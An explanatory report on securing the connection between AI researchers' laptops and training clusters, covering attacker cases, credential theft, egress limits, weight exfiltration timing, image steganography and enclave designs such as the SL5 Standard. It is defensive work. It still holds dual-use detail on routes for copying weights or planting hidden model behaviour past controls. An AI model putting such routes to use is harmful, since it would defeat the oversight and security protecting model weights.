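# How AI researchers connect to training clusters: remote editors, hosted notebooks, virtual desktops and dedicated workstations

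## The path from a researcher's laptop to a training cluster

A training cluster is a group of servers, each with several graphics processors (GPUs), on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a mid-sized cluster in Japan with 100 servers, or nodes, of eight GPUs each and two petabytes of shared storage. Researchers rarely sit near such machines. They connect from a laptop, often the same one they use for email and web browsing. The laptop connects to the research zone, the part of the organisation's network that holds the cluster, its storage and the model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

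The connection has to support a full day's work, but anyone who takes over the laptop can also use it to get into the cluster. Designs differ a good deal in how much access they give an intruder and how much they slow the researcher down.

### A working day on the cluster

Researchers spend much of the day editing code. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, gives its researchers a command that opens the editor VS Code on its cluster. The same command can also request a GPU, 32 GB of memory and four processor cores. The editor's window appears on the laptop, while the files and running programs stay on a remote machine called the development host. Mila's researchers still need a terminal to move around the file system, run commands and manage jobs.

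A job is a program plus a request for hardware. The researcher submits it to a scheduler, commonly Slurm, which holds it in a queue and starts it when enough nodes are free. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers two research clusters of about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, where users submitted about 7,200 and 4,400 jobs a day, respectively. Most jobs are small. On SAKURAONE, a cluster that a single language-model project used exclusively, 76.9% of jobs ran on one node and together used 1.8% of the GPU time, while the 3.3% of jobs that ran on 17 or more nodes used 73.3%.

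The small jobs include preparing datasets and evaluating models, and their GPUs often sit idle. Median utilisation on one-node jobs was 23.4%. When code breaks, a researcher can ask the scheduler for an interactive session on a GPU node, which lets them type commands, see the results at once and step through the failing program. Failures tend to come early. Konishi and colleagues found that the 16.9% of jobs that failed used only 0.3% of GPU time. A researcher may fix and rerun a program many times in an afternoon, so even a small connection delay adds up.

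Researchers also need to monitor long runs. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of SAKURAONE's GPU time. Most of that time wasn't wasted, because researchers set a generous maximum length, follow the loss curve (a plot of the model's error as training proceeds) and stop the run once it has converged or stalled. To do this, they need to see the plots on their screens while the job is running.

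Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. SAKURAONE's designers planned for a 70-billion-parameter model whose training would write multi-terabyte checkpoints every hour. A researcher who wants to know how the model behaves at some point in training loads a checkpoint onto a GPU node and sends it prompts. The laptop receives a paragraph of text, a number or a chart. Nearly every restrictive design relies on the fact that the weights have to be close to the GPUs but don't need to be close to the researcher.

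### What needs protecting

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB. This size makes them slow to steal if the research zone has an egress limit, which is a cap on the data leaving it. With a limit of 1 GB a day, copying out the weights would take about 140 days.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, take up far less space than its weights. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that an insight may fit in a few lines of pseudocode and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. An egress limit sized to stop weights will therefore not stop an insight. They also note that stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers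 to apply it, though that thief can keep applying it to later models.

An attacker who copies a key, token or browser cookie from the laptop may be able to log in from another machine. Some of these credentials have to be on the laptop for the connection to work.

The integrity of training runs is easier to overlook, because an attacker can damage it without copying weights or anything else. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour, and argues that it gets too little attention. Researchers ordinarily have permission to change training code and launch jobs. An attacker who gains these permissions could plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

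### One connection, step by step

Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs, is a good example because its builders have published the whole route. The steps below follow *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024).

1. On the laptop, the researcher runs a small program that takes the public half of a key pair for SSH, the standard protocol for an encrypted command line on a remote machine. The private half stays on the laptop. The program sends the researcher to a login page.
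2. An identity provider, for most users their own university, checks who the person is. A portal confirms that they belong to an active project, and a certificate authority then signs the public key. According to BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine, the resulting certificate works for 12 hours.
3. The laptop connects to the access gateway, the controlled entry point to the research zone. At Isambard-AI this is a bastion, a stripped-down server whose only task is to pass SSH connections inward. Staff can cut off one user there, or everybody.
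4. The connection ends at a login node, which serves as the development host. The researcher now has a command line inside the research zone.
5. From the login node the researcher asks Slurm for GPUs, either for a batch job that runs unattended or for an interactive session.
6. The job reads its data from shared storage and writes its checkpoints there.

Researchers don't see most of these steps in normal use. The program from step 1 can add a shortcut to the laptop's SSH settings, which lets the researcher connect all the way to the cluster with one short command.

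All the identity checks happen before the session opens. After that, the login node, Slurm and the file system act on the account's permissions and cannot distinguish the researcher's commands from those sent by malware on the laptop. The certificate's expiry does not close the session, because SSH servers check the certificate when a connection opens. On Isambard's login nodes, an idle shell closes only after 24 hours.

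### The four zones and the login node

The US standards agency, NIST, publishes the standard description of such systems. Its Special Publication 800-223, *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), divides a supercomputer into four zones.

| Zone | What it contains | How a researcher reaches it | Typical threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, web portals, data transfer nodes | Directly, after authentication | Password guessing, session hijacking |
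| Management | Scheduler, configuration, logs, monitoring | Only through scheduler commands | Takeover of services that act on users' behalf |
| High-performance computing | Compute nodes, often with GPUs | Through jobs and interactive sessions | Leaks between users who share nodes, escape from containers |
| Data storage | Fast shared file systems, archives | Through nodes that mount those file systems | Corruption or deletion of data, mishandling of sensitive files |

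Only the access zone connects to outside networks. The other three correspond to the research zone. Real systems differ slightly from this scheme. Isambard-AI, for example, places its login nodes behind the bastion, next to the computer, and adds a separate zone for security monitoring.

A login node is a server on which users get a command line for starting jobs. Researchers need one because the scheduler normally accepts requests only from machines inside the perimeter, so they cannot submit jobs directly from a laptop. Many people share each login node, and Guo and colleagues warn that users may be able to see each other's commands and use network ports that others have opened. Login nodes also have little computing power by design, and BriCS strictly limits how much processor time users may take on them. Researchers therefore do serious debugging on a compute node. The development host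 can be a login node, a compute node, or a container on either.

Most of these file systems rely on each connected node's operating system to enforce permissions, a weakness that affects every later design choice. A rogue machine that mounts the file system directly gains control of everything on it, so Guo and colleagues advise against mounting one outside its security boundary unless the protocol itself authenticates users. Depending on configuration, administrator rights on one compute node may amount to administrator rights on all of them.

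The 2024 scheme covers supercomputing in general, including weather models. Its companion, Special Publication 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), tailors 60 security controls to such systems, partly to protect AI models.

### Four families of design

The connection can take many forms. Sorting them by what crosses the boundary between the laptop and the research zone is more useful than sorting them by product name.

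- Commands and files cross it when a researcher uses SSH or a remote editor. The laptop sends instructions, and the contents of files travel in both directions.
- Web traffic crosses it when the researcher works in a browser-based editor or a hosted notebook, a document that mixes code with its results and whose code runs on a remote server. Isambard-AI offers this route as well. The researcher opens a web address and logs in, the request BriCS shows as "Pending in queue" gets its turn, and a notebook opens on a compute node.
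- Pixels and keystrokes cross it when the researcher uses a virtual desktop. The editor, the files and the browser for internal pages all run on a remote server, and the laptop receives a picture of the screen.
- Traffic from a dedicated device is all that crosses it when the gateway turns everyday laptops away. Researchers then use a privileged access workstation, a locked-down computer with no email or general web browsing.

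Requiring a dedicated workstation restricts which machine may connect but not what it sends, so an organisation can combine this requirement with remote editors, hosted notebooks or virtual desktops. The workstation might run SSH or show a virtual desktop.

Some tools can belong to either of two families, depending on whether the researcher opens them in a browser or a desktop program. BriCS's user guide *Visual Studio Code (VS Code)* explains how to run the editor on a compute node through a remote tunnel and work in it either way. The procedure requires a GitHub account, so the login also involves an outside company.

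### OpenAI's architecture in June 2024

The companies that train the most capable models publish little about how their researchers connect to training clusters. An exception is OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which McKay called "a rare glimpse" in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. OpenAI's account dates from 5 June 2024, and the company has since isolated its workloads further and reduced standing privileges, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

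In 2024 logins went through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which can apply risk-based checks when a session starts and flag unusual logins. Users connected to the research environments over a VPN, an encrypted private link. There the company used Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers across many servers, whereas Isambard-AI uses Slurm. Kubernetes roles limited what each person or program could do, and further policies restricted every workload's privileges and network access.

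An internal service named AccessManager controlled access to sensitive resources and sent each request to designated approvers. Access to storage that held model weights needed approval from more than one person and expired unless someone renewed it. The storage had private network links to reduce its exposure to the internet. Programs in the research environment could contact only internet destinations on an approved list.

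These controls vary in how well they protect against an attacker who holds a researcher's laptop. If the researcher's access to the weights has lapsed, the attacker must request it again and get past several approvers, but access that is still active needs no further approval. The rule on outgoing traffic blocks a direct upload from the cluster to an unauthorised server. It may not stop data from flowing back to the laptop through the researcher's own session, because that session is an authorised path and OpenAI described no cap on it. There may well have been a cap, since the company deliberately withheld the details of its detection systems. Training code is more exposed than weights if the researcher is already reading it on the laptop's screen. OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes requires exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate.

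The account mentions the VPN but no editor, notebook or desktop. A VPN can carry traffic for all of them, so outsiders can't tell from the account which kind of setup OpenAI's researchers used. Detailed public descriptions come from academic and national clusters such as Mila's and Isambard-AI. Those exist largely for open research, and Isambard-AI handles nothing above "Official", the lowest of Britain's three tiers of government classification. Their documentation doesn't show whether a company guarding an unreleased model works in a similar way.

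## What an attacker gains from a compromised laptop

A compromised laptop may have been stolen, or it may have been running malware unnoticed for months. A design that protects against theft may not protect against malware. To compare designs fairly, an assessor has to assume the same degree of attacker control over the everyday laptop in every case and ask the same questions about each design.

### Four cases and four questions

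The mildest case is the theft of a locked laptop. If the disk is encrypted and the passcode is hard to guess, the thief gets little beyond the hardware. The organisation can revoke the laptop's credentials once the researcher reports the loss.

Infostealers do more harm and are harder to notice. This malware copies files, keys, tokens and browser cookies, sends them to the attacker's server and may never run again. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes a market in which attackers bundle, trade and sell this access, so the person who uses a stolen cookie may have bought it from someone else.

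Malware that stays on the laptop and runs under the researcher's account can do whatever the researcher's own programs can do. It can read files, type into an open terminal and send requests through a logged-in browser.

An attacker with full control of the operating system can also read any program's memory, change what appears on the screen and make the security software report that the machine is healthy. Some malware that gives this control hides in firmware, the code that runs before the operating system starts, and survives reinstalling the operating system.

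For each design, the assessor then asks:

1. Can the attacker log in from another machine? This is credential theft, the copying of a key, token or cookie for use elsewhere.
2. Can the attacker act through a session that the researcher has already opened? This is live-session misuse.
3. Can the attacker copy data in bulk?
4. Does the attacker keep access after the organisation wipes the laptop?

Wiping a compromised laptop does not undo changes the attacker made inside the research zone. An attacker who has spent an hour there may have added an SSH key to the researcher's account, scheduled a job that connects to an outside server, or created a new access token.

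The table shows what an attacker gains under a deliberately simple design: SSH with a certificate that lasts 12 hours, a private key stored in an ordinary file, no check on the device and no egress limit.

| State of the laptop | Log in from elsewhere? | Use a live session? | Copy in bulk? | Keep access after a wipe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen while locked, disk encrypted | No | No | No | No |
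| Malware copied files and cookies once | Yes, until they expire | No | Yes, after logging in | Until they expire, or longer through a planted key or token |
| Malware stays and acts as the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | As above |
| Attacker controls the operating system | Yes | Yes, and can hide it from the user | Yes | As above, and firmware malware may survive the wipe |

### Three intrusions that began on a developer's machine

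CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests other companies' software, lost customers' secrets through a stolen cookie. Malware on an engineer's laptop copied the cookie for a single sign-on session, the shared login that opens a company's internal tools. Because the engineer had already passed two-factor authentication, the cookie let the attackers in without it. They used it from a remote location, according to Help Net Security's *CircleCI breach post-mortem* (2023). The engineer could generate production access tokens as part of regular duties, and the attackers used those privileges to copy customers' tokens and keys from several databases. The malware arrived on 16 December 2022. According to SecurityWeek (2023), the first alert came on 29 December and the cause was discovered on 4 January.

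In the 2022 LastPass intrusion, a hacker first compromised an employee's corporate laptop and took encrypted company credentials from the development environment, according to ICO's *Password manager provider fined* (2025), a summary by Britain's data protection regulator. Only four senior employees had access to the keys that would decrypt them. The next day the hacker targeted one of the four at home, on a personal computer whose media-streaming software had a known flaw, and a keylogger recorded the employee's master password. According to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*, a "trusted device" cookie got the hacker past multi-factor authentication, and one master password opened both the personal and the business password vaults. The business vault held the cloud access key and the decryption key for the customer backup. LastPass had kept the keys away from the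 systems the hacker had already entered, but an employee could still open them on a computer the company did not manage.

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after compromising the Mac of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. Safe reported in March 2025, in an account prepared with the security firm Mandiant, that the attackers had used stolen session tokens for its Amazon cloud account to bypass multi-factor authentication. Safe required a new multi-factor check every 12 hours, so the attackers worked within the developer's active sessions. About two weeks after the initial compromise, they changed the code of Safe's website, and several people at Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer. The attackers did not need to copy any large file, and the closest equivalent at an AI company is a small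 change to training code.

### What login protections stop

A hardware security key is a device that signs login requests with a private key it never releases. The browser ties each signature to the website's domain, so a signature made on a fake login page won't work on the real site. This defeats phishing, and an attacker who has only the password cannot log in. However, the key does not protect the cookie or token that the site issues after login. Weeden and Ho, in a white paper for the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind these keys, warn that attackers who fail at the login will turn to the credentials issued after it. CircleCI's attackers stole such a credential, and a stronger second factor would not have stopped them from using it.

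Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen credential works. A 12-hour certificate stolen at noon expires by midnight, whereas an ordinary SSH key may work for years. But 12 hours is long enough for an attacker to set up another way in. The expiry also helps little if the malware has taken the browser cookie for the identity provider, because the attacker may be able to use it to request a new certificate.

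Device checks restrict logins to machines that the organisation manages. If LastPass had required a managed device to open the business vault, the employee's home computer would not have qualified. A managed laptop typically proves its identity with a private key in its security chip, and software on it may report whether the disk is encrypted and the updates are current. That report is weaker evidence than the key, because an attacker who fully controls the operating system can falsify much of it.

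Device-bound browser sessions address the theft that CircleCI suffered. The mechanism, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), works in four steps:

1. After a login, the website asks the browser to register the session and sends it a challenge, a random value to sign.
2. The browser creates a key pair, with the private key in the laptop's security chip, and returns the public key and the signed challenge.
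3. The website issues a cookie that lasts only a short time, for example a few minutes.
4. When the cookie expires, the browser signs a new challenge to get the next one.

A thief can still copy the cookie, but can use it only for those few minutes and can't renew it from another machine. Ackerman and colleagues argue that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system, because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies.

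Malware that is present when a session begins can defeat device-bound sessions. W3C's draft web standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), acknowledges that attackers who tamper with the browser at registration can bind the session to a key they control. Single sign-on creates a similar weakness because most identity providers do not ask for a password again if the user is already logged in. Malware with brief access to the laptop can therefore log in to a second website on its own and register a key that it can export. To prevent this, the draft proposes that the second website require the same key that the identity provider already trusts.

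### Device-bound sessions in late 2026

Support for DBSC is uneven. Chrome offers it on Windows, where it has been on by default for Google accounts since 28 May 2026 and administrators have no setting to turn it off, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues reported that session theft fell significantly in Google's early deployment but gave no figure.

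Macs are behind in support for Device Bound Session Credentials. Chrome 147 began a gradual rollout on macOS, but Helme found, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, that Google had placed his Mac in a comparison group, with the service that creates the keys switched off. His browser accepted the website's offer and then silently failed to register. In February 2026, *Intent to Ship*, on Chrome's feature tracker (Chromestatus, 2026), listed no position from the teams behind the Firefox and Safari engines and gave no specific plan for Linux beyond eventual support.

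Each website also has to add the server side of the protocol, so protection for Google accounts doesn't extend to a laboratory's own notebook server or job portal unless its operators build it in. In a browser that doesn't support DBSC, the session continues with an ordinary cookie, as Helme explains. This makes DBSC easy to deploy but leaves those sessions open to theft. Weeden and Ho advise that servers in tightly controlled environments be able to refuse unbound sessions, and refusing them seems right for a gateway to model weights.

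DBSC protects only browser cookies. Many command-line tools hold access tokens instead, and a related standard called DPoP can protect these by making the program sign each request. SSH also supports keeping private keys in hardware.

### Why a live session remains open to misuse

All these protections verify that the right person or device is at the other end of the connection. Malware acting as the user on the researcher's own laptop passes these checks because the certificate is valid, the laptop is on the approved list and the browser holds the correct key. W3C's stated non-goals therefore include preventing access to the session while the attacker remains on the device. The malware can't extract the private key from the security chip, but it can probably use the chip to sign.

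If every new connection requires a touch on a hardware key, malware has to wait until the researcher touches the key or use a connection that is already open. An attacker with full control of the operating system can show the researcher one request while sending the key another.

Binding credentials to the laptop still has considerable value, because it forces the attacker to work from that laptop. The attacker can act only while it is awake and online, and the organisation may have monitoring software on it. Once the organisation wipes the laptop, the attacker loses access unless they have planted something elsewhere.

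Limiting what an attacker can do during a live session requires restricting the session itself, such as by denying it read access to the weights, requiring another person's approval, or capping how much data can leave.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to copy data over a network link is:

time = size ÷ rate

File sizes are usually given in bytes and network rates in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a 1 TB checkpoint is 8 trillion bits. At 1 Gbit/s (a billion bits per second), copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 Mbit/s, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

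A 10 MB code repository contains 80 million bits and takes eight seconds at the slower rate.

| Data | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB checkpoint | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 2.7 years |
| 140 GB of weights | 19 minutes | 1.3 days | 140 days |
| 10 MB code repository | 0.08 seconds | 8 seconds | 1% of one day's allowance |

To make copying the repository take 9.3 days, the egress limit would have to be 100 bits per second. At that rate, a plain terminal window of 24 lines by 80 characters would take about two and a half minutes to fill, so nobody could work through the connection. Egress limits protect weights because the weights are vastly larger than anything a researcher needs to see, but code and algorithmic insights have no such margin. For those, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, so that fewer computers hold an insight and fewer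 people know all of it.

The 140 GB row matters because a checkpoint may contain much more than the model. Training software often saves working values for each parameter so that it can resume an interrupted run. A thief who only wants to use the model doesn't need to copy those values, and can shrink the file further by storing each weight with fewer bits, at some loss of quality. A limit based on the size of the full checkpoint is therefore too high.

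The limit also has to be low enough that copying a checkpoint takes longer than defenders need to notice an intrusion. CircleCI received its first alert 13 days after the infection. An attacker copying at a steady 10 Mbit/s would have had the whole 1 TB checkpoint more than three days before that alert. A limit of about 7 Mbit/s would stretch the transfer to 13 days, and a limit of about 1 Mbit/s would stretch it to 90 days. These figures assume that the transfer raises no alarm. Copying at a steady 10 Mbit/s moves 108 GB a day, which ought to stand out if most researchers download far less.

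The bandwidth cap has to cover every route out of the research zone. If it applies to each session separately, an attacker with ten sessions at 10 Mbit/s can copy 1 TB in about 22 hours. If it covers only traffic to laptops, an attacker can use a live session to start an upload directly from the cluster, where a 10 Gbit/s connection would move 1 TB in 13 minutes. Virtual desktops remove ordinary file transfer, but an attacker could still copy data through the screen image.

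### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic has published more than most AI companies about how it defends model weights against this kind of attack. In May 2025 it adopted the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which on the security side aim to stop most attackers from stealing weights. The compromise of employee devices is the first of six attack routes in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Three of the controls bear directly on it:

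- Egress limits apply to the environments that hold weights. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and said it expected to lower the limits over time, until an attacker could hardly finish copying a model before someone noticed.
- Endpoint allow-listing lets only approved programs run on employees' devices.
- Two-party authorisation applies to anyone who needs access to weights. The employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and obtains a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

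Allow-listing is the only one of the three that tries to keep malware from running. Anthropic claims only that it blocks "less sophisticated malware" when combined with the company's detection software. Researchers' laptops are hard to protect this way because researchers need tools such as Python and a command shell, and an approved copy of Python will run a malicious script unless something else stops it.

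Two-party authorisation, such as OpenAI's approval rule, stops an attacker who controls one account only while that account has no active permission. The second person also needs a reliable way to see what they are approving. Bybit required several approvals, but the approvers relied on a website that the attackers had altered.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed ten notable controls, several of them aimed at logins from elsewhere. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can authenticate to systems containing weights. Privileged cloud identities must authenticate again every hour. The company's systems also reject operations on sensitive resources requested from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. That last rule would probably have prevented a theft like CircleCI's, in which the attackers used the cookie from a remote location. It would not stop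 malware on an approved laptop already connected to an approved network. Neither document gives the rate of the egress limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

ASL-3 leaves some attackers out of scope, including state programmes that target the company specifically. It also excludes what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Malware acting as the user on such a person's laptop can reach much the same systems as the insider. An ordinary criminal using that malware would still be in scope, but Anthropic would have to stop the criminal with controls that it does not claim are sufficient against the insider.

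Concern about AI-driven hacking has since changed Anthropic's assessment. Cyber risk was the main reason for revisions to its August 2026 report, including those to the appendix on weight security, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's longer-term option is isolation. In 2025 it described egress limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems, in case weights eventually have to move there. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap reported a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, built mostly to test how much those practices would reduce productivity. The company had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run inference, the use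 of finished models, in isolated environments "in the near future". It also aimed to broadly harden its internal systems by 1 July 2027. The public roadmap, which is partly redacted, gives no date for moving researchers' everyday work into isolation.

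## Choosing where code, interactive sessions and AI agents run

An organisation can protect its model weights from a hijacked laptop without isolating all its research, by choosing which machine researchers connect to for each kind of work. SSH, hosted notebooks and virtual desktops all give the user the permissions of an account on a remote machine. If that machine and account have no way to read the weights, malware on the laptop can't read them through the session either. The choice of machine therefore comes before the choice of editor or gateway.

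### Four places to work

| Placement | What the researcher can do | What a hijacked session reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Code on the laptop, jobs submitted remotely | Edit with any tool, even offline, but wait in the queue to try anything on a cluster GPU | The local code and its history, credentials stored with it, and whatever the researcher's jobs can read |
| Shared login node | Edit next to the data, run light tests, submit jobs | Every file the account can read on mounted storage, the scheduler, and possibly other users' sessions |
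| Personal development host in a zone without weights | Edit, run and debug with small or public models, submit jobs | The researcher's code, tokens kept on the host, and the job submission service |
| Interactive session on a node that can read weights | Step through a failing training program, load a checkpoint and inspect it | The weights, which the attacker can copy, alter or run in place |

Keeping code on the laptop avoids leaving a session into the cluster open, but the laptop still has to send jobs to a service that accepts them from outside the perimeter. An attacker can submit jobs too. Because a job is a program, the attacker's job can read any checkpoint that the researcher's jobs can read and print it into the log piece by piece. The organisation has to restrict what these jobs may read and how much output they return.

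This arrangement does not protect the code itself. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how a malicious version of an open-source package reached two employees' devices. The company then found unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories those employees could reach. The attackers took a limited amount of credential material and no other code or information. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update by 12 June.

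A researcher who works on a login node doesn't need to copy code or data to a laptop. If an attacker compromises the laptop, the danger depends largely on whether the node mounts the storage that holds the weights. If it does, and the researcher's account has permission to read them, the attacker can take them with a copy command. Sharing the node adds to the risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw that gives administrator rights can take over every session on it. If fifty people are logged in, one compromised laptop may expose all their accounts.

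A personal development host is a virtual machine or container for one researcher. In the safer version, it is in a network zone with no route to the weights. It may have its own GPU, so the researcher can debug with a small or public model before submitting the real job. If the host is compromised, administrators can delete it and rebuild it from a clean image. This removes anything the attacker planted on the host, but not any changes they made to the code repository.

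Two common conveniences undermine this separation:

- Many clusters give each user one home directory on every machine. If the development host mounts the same directory as the nodes with weights, an attacker can edit a startup file on the host and wait for it to run on one of those nodes.
- The job submission service may run any program it receives with access to the weights. The attacker then has the same route as from the laptop.

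An interactive session on a node that holds model weights is the most useful placement and the hardest to defend. An egress limit slows down copying of the weights, but an attacker can still prompt the model for hours, because the text it produces is small enough to export under the limit. They can also alter a checkpoint so that the next training run starts from a tampered copy. Expiring permissions and a second approver reduce the time an attacker has to do this.

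The development host without weights looks like the best default for everyday editing and debugging. Researchers lose little by working there when they are preparing data or fixing bugs that also appear with a small model. A program that evaluates the real model has to run where the weights are, but researchers can still write it on the development host and submit it as a job.

### The SL5 Standard and its Weight Enclaves

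*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation a strict rule. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. It means security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. The standard models such an operation as 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The non-profit SL5 Task Force published version 0.1, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that AI companies could reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

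The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, so researchers can't connect from an everyday laptop and instead work from access-controlled rooms. The network contains isolated subnetworks, called Weight Enclaves, for all work that needs direct access to the protected models, including training, fine-tuning, inference and the study of a model's internals.

Weight Enclaves run only approved software. Code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before deployment, and the GPUs or other AI chips check the signature before running the code. The standard prohibits interactive coding environments in the enclaves, so a researcher can't open a notebook there, change a line and run it again.

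Rapid experiments belong in the wider SL5 network, which permits code that has not passed full human review. Under the standard, the main intended use is automated AI research, in which a protected model stays in its enclave and writes experiments that the network runs outside it, in confined machines with few privileges. For a human researcher, the wider network serves much the same purpose as a development host in a zone without weights.

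Under the ban, a researcher can't attach a debugger to a training program that crashes in an enclave. Instead, they read the logs that leave the enclave and try to reproduce the fault with a smaller model in the wider network. Then they write a fix, have it tested and signed, and run the program again. If testing and signing take 30 minutes, ten attempts mean five hours of waiting. Many faults show up on a small model, but some appear only with the full model on thousands of GPUs, and for those the researcher has to guess which measurements to add to the next signed version.

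Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, has an additional problem with data volume. It often uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token (roughly, each piece of a word). A researcher who saves one set per layer produces:

bytes per token = layers × values per layer × bytes per value

In a model with 80 layers, 8,192 values per layer and two bytes per value, the activations for one token take up about 1.3 MB. An egress limit of 1 GB a day would allow the transfer of activations for about 760 tokens, or a page or two of text. Sending activations to the development host for analysis is therefore impractical at any limit that protects the weights.

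Thiergart and colleagues propose moving the analysis to the data. Systems that need large volumes of data run inside the enclave, where reading it uses none of the boundary's bandwidth, and only processed results leave. A program might aggregate its measurements, extract the few numbers the researcher needs, or send only a model's answer without its long written reasoning. The standard also suggests that a protected model could send out a high-level plan for an experiment for less capable models in the wider network to carry out.

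This approach handles bandwidth better than exploration. In interpretability work, one result often determines the next question, and researchers would need newly signed code for any question the existing program doesn't cover. The standard allows access to enclaves through programming interfaces, so an organisation could sign a tool that accepts a prompt and a layer number and returns a summary. Researchers could then explore without writing code in the enclave. But the more general the tool becomes, the closer it gets to the interactive environment that the standard prohibits.

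A related weakness is what the standard calls a composition attack, in which someone extracts data by combining individually approved operations. The standard suggests that the chips' firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or that only larger blocks of code that someone has verified as a whole could be allowed. It lists as an open question whether such checks are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

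The size of the outbound limit is also unsettled, because the standard leaves each organisation to calculate it from the size of its models and the threats it expects. The standard requires hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker goes undetected. If the model weights aren't much larger than the outputs that need to leave, the standard calls for other controls.

An organisation can adopt the central idea without an air gap by prohibiting interactive sessions on nodes that hold weights, requiring review for jobs that read the weights, and letting researchers work freely on separate development hosts. This leaves code and algorithmic insights more exposed than under the full standard, because an internet-connected laptop can still reach the development hosts. It also makes attackers more likely to target the people who review and sign the code, who need to understand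 it well enough to notice a hidden change.

### Moving files in and out

Researchers in a restricted zone still need to bring in code, software packages and datasets, which can contain malware or poisoned training data. They also need to take out plots and results, and these files can leak model weights or insights.

Packages are the most frequent import. A typical Python project depends on many of them, normally downloaded from public sites. In a zone without internet access, researchers can install them from an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of approved versions. The mirror can also hold back new releases for several days, in the hope that someone discovers a malicious one before researchers install it. OpenAI was introducing a minimum release age when the TanStack attack happened, but the two affected devices had not yet received the settings that would have prevented the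 malicious download.

For other incoming data, the SL5 Standard requires a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Software screens everything a model might take as input, including datasets, prompts, code and images. Data that passes can enter the network, and people review all or a sample of what the software flags. The standard states that even the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The staging area therefore stops known malware more reliably than it stops a carefully poisoned dataset.

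Trusted research environments, the secure systems in which approved researchers analyse health records and similar data, have a comparable checkpoint for files that leave. They call it an airlock. Details vary, but it typically works as follows:

1. The researcher copies a file into a holding area and explains what it contains.
2. The system freezes that copy, so nobody can change it after the check.
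3. A reviewer opens the file, often after an automated scan. With health data, the reviewer looks for anything that could identify a patient, such as a table cell that counts only two people.
4. If the reviewer approves, the system copies the file to the other side. The researcher has no permission to do this directly.

An AI company can use the same procedure, but its reviewers have a harder task. They can recognise a loss curve, but they can't see whether someone has hidden data in the lowest bit of each colour value. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million such values, enough to hide 375 kB. Smuggling out 140 GB of weights this way would take about 373,000 images, which any sensible quota would stop, but a 10 MB code repository would need only 27 images. Saving each image again at lower quality would destroy most data hidden this way. It wouldn't stop a file that openly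 describes a training method in words the reviewer doesn't recognise as sensitive.

Review also takes time, and researchers can't wait for approval each time a loss curve updates. It makes more sense to keep plots and logs in the research zone, where researchers can view them through their session, and to use the airlock only for files that have to leave. Small text files could pass automatically under a daily quota, with human review above it. Like an egress limit, the quota has to cover all accounts together as well as each user. A virtual desktop's clipboard also needs a limit, since users can copy text through it and bypass the airlock.

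### How a Git push defeats the other limits

Git is the standard system for tracking versions of code, and its push command copies a researcher's changes to another server. Researchers may push many times a day, so an administrator may well let the research zone connect to an outside code-hosting service.

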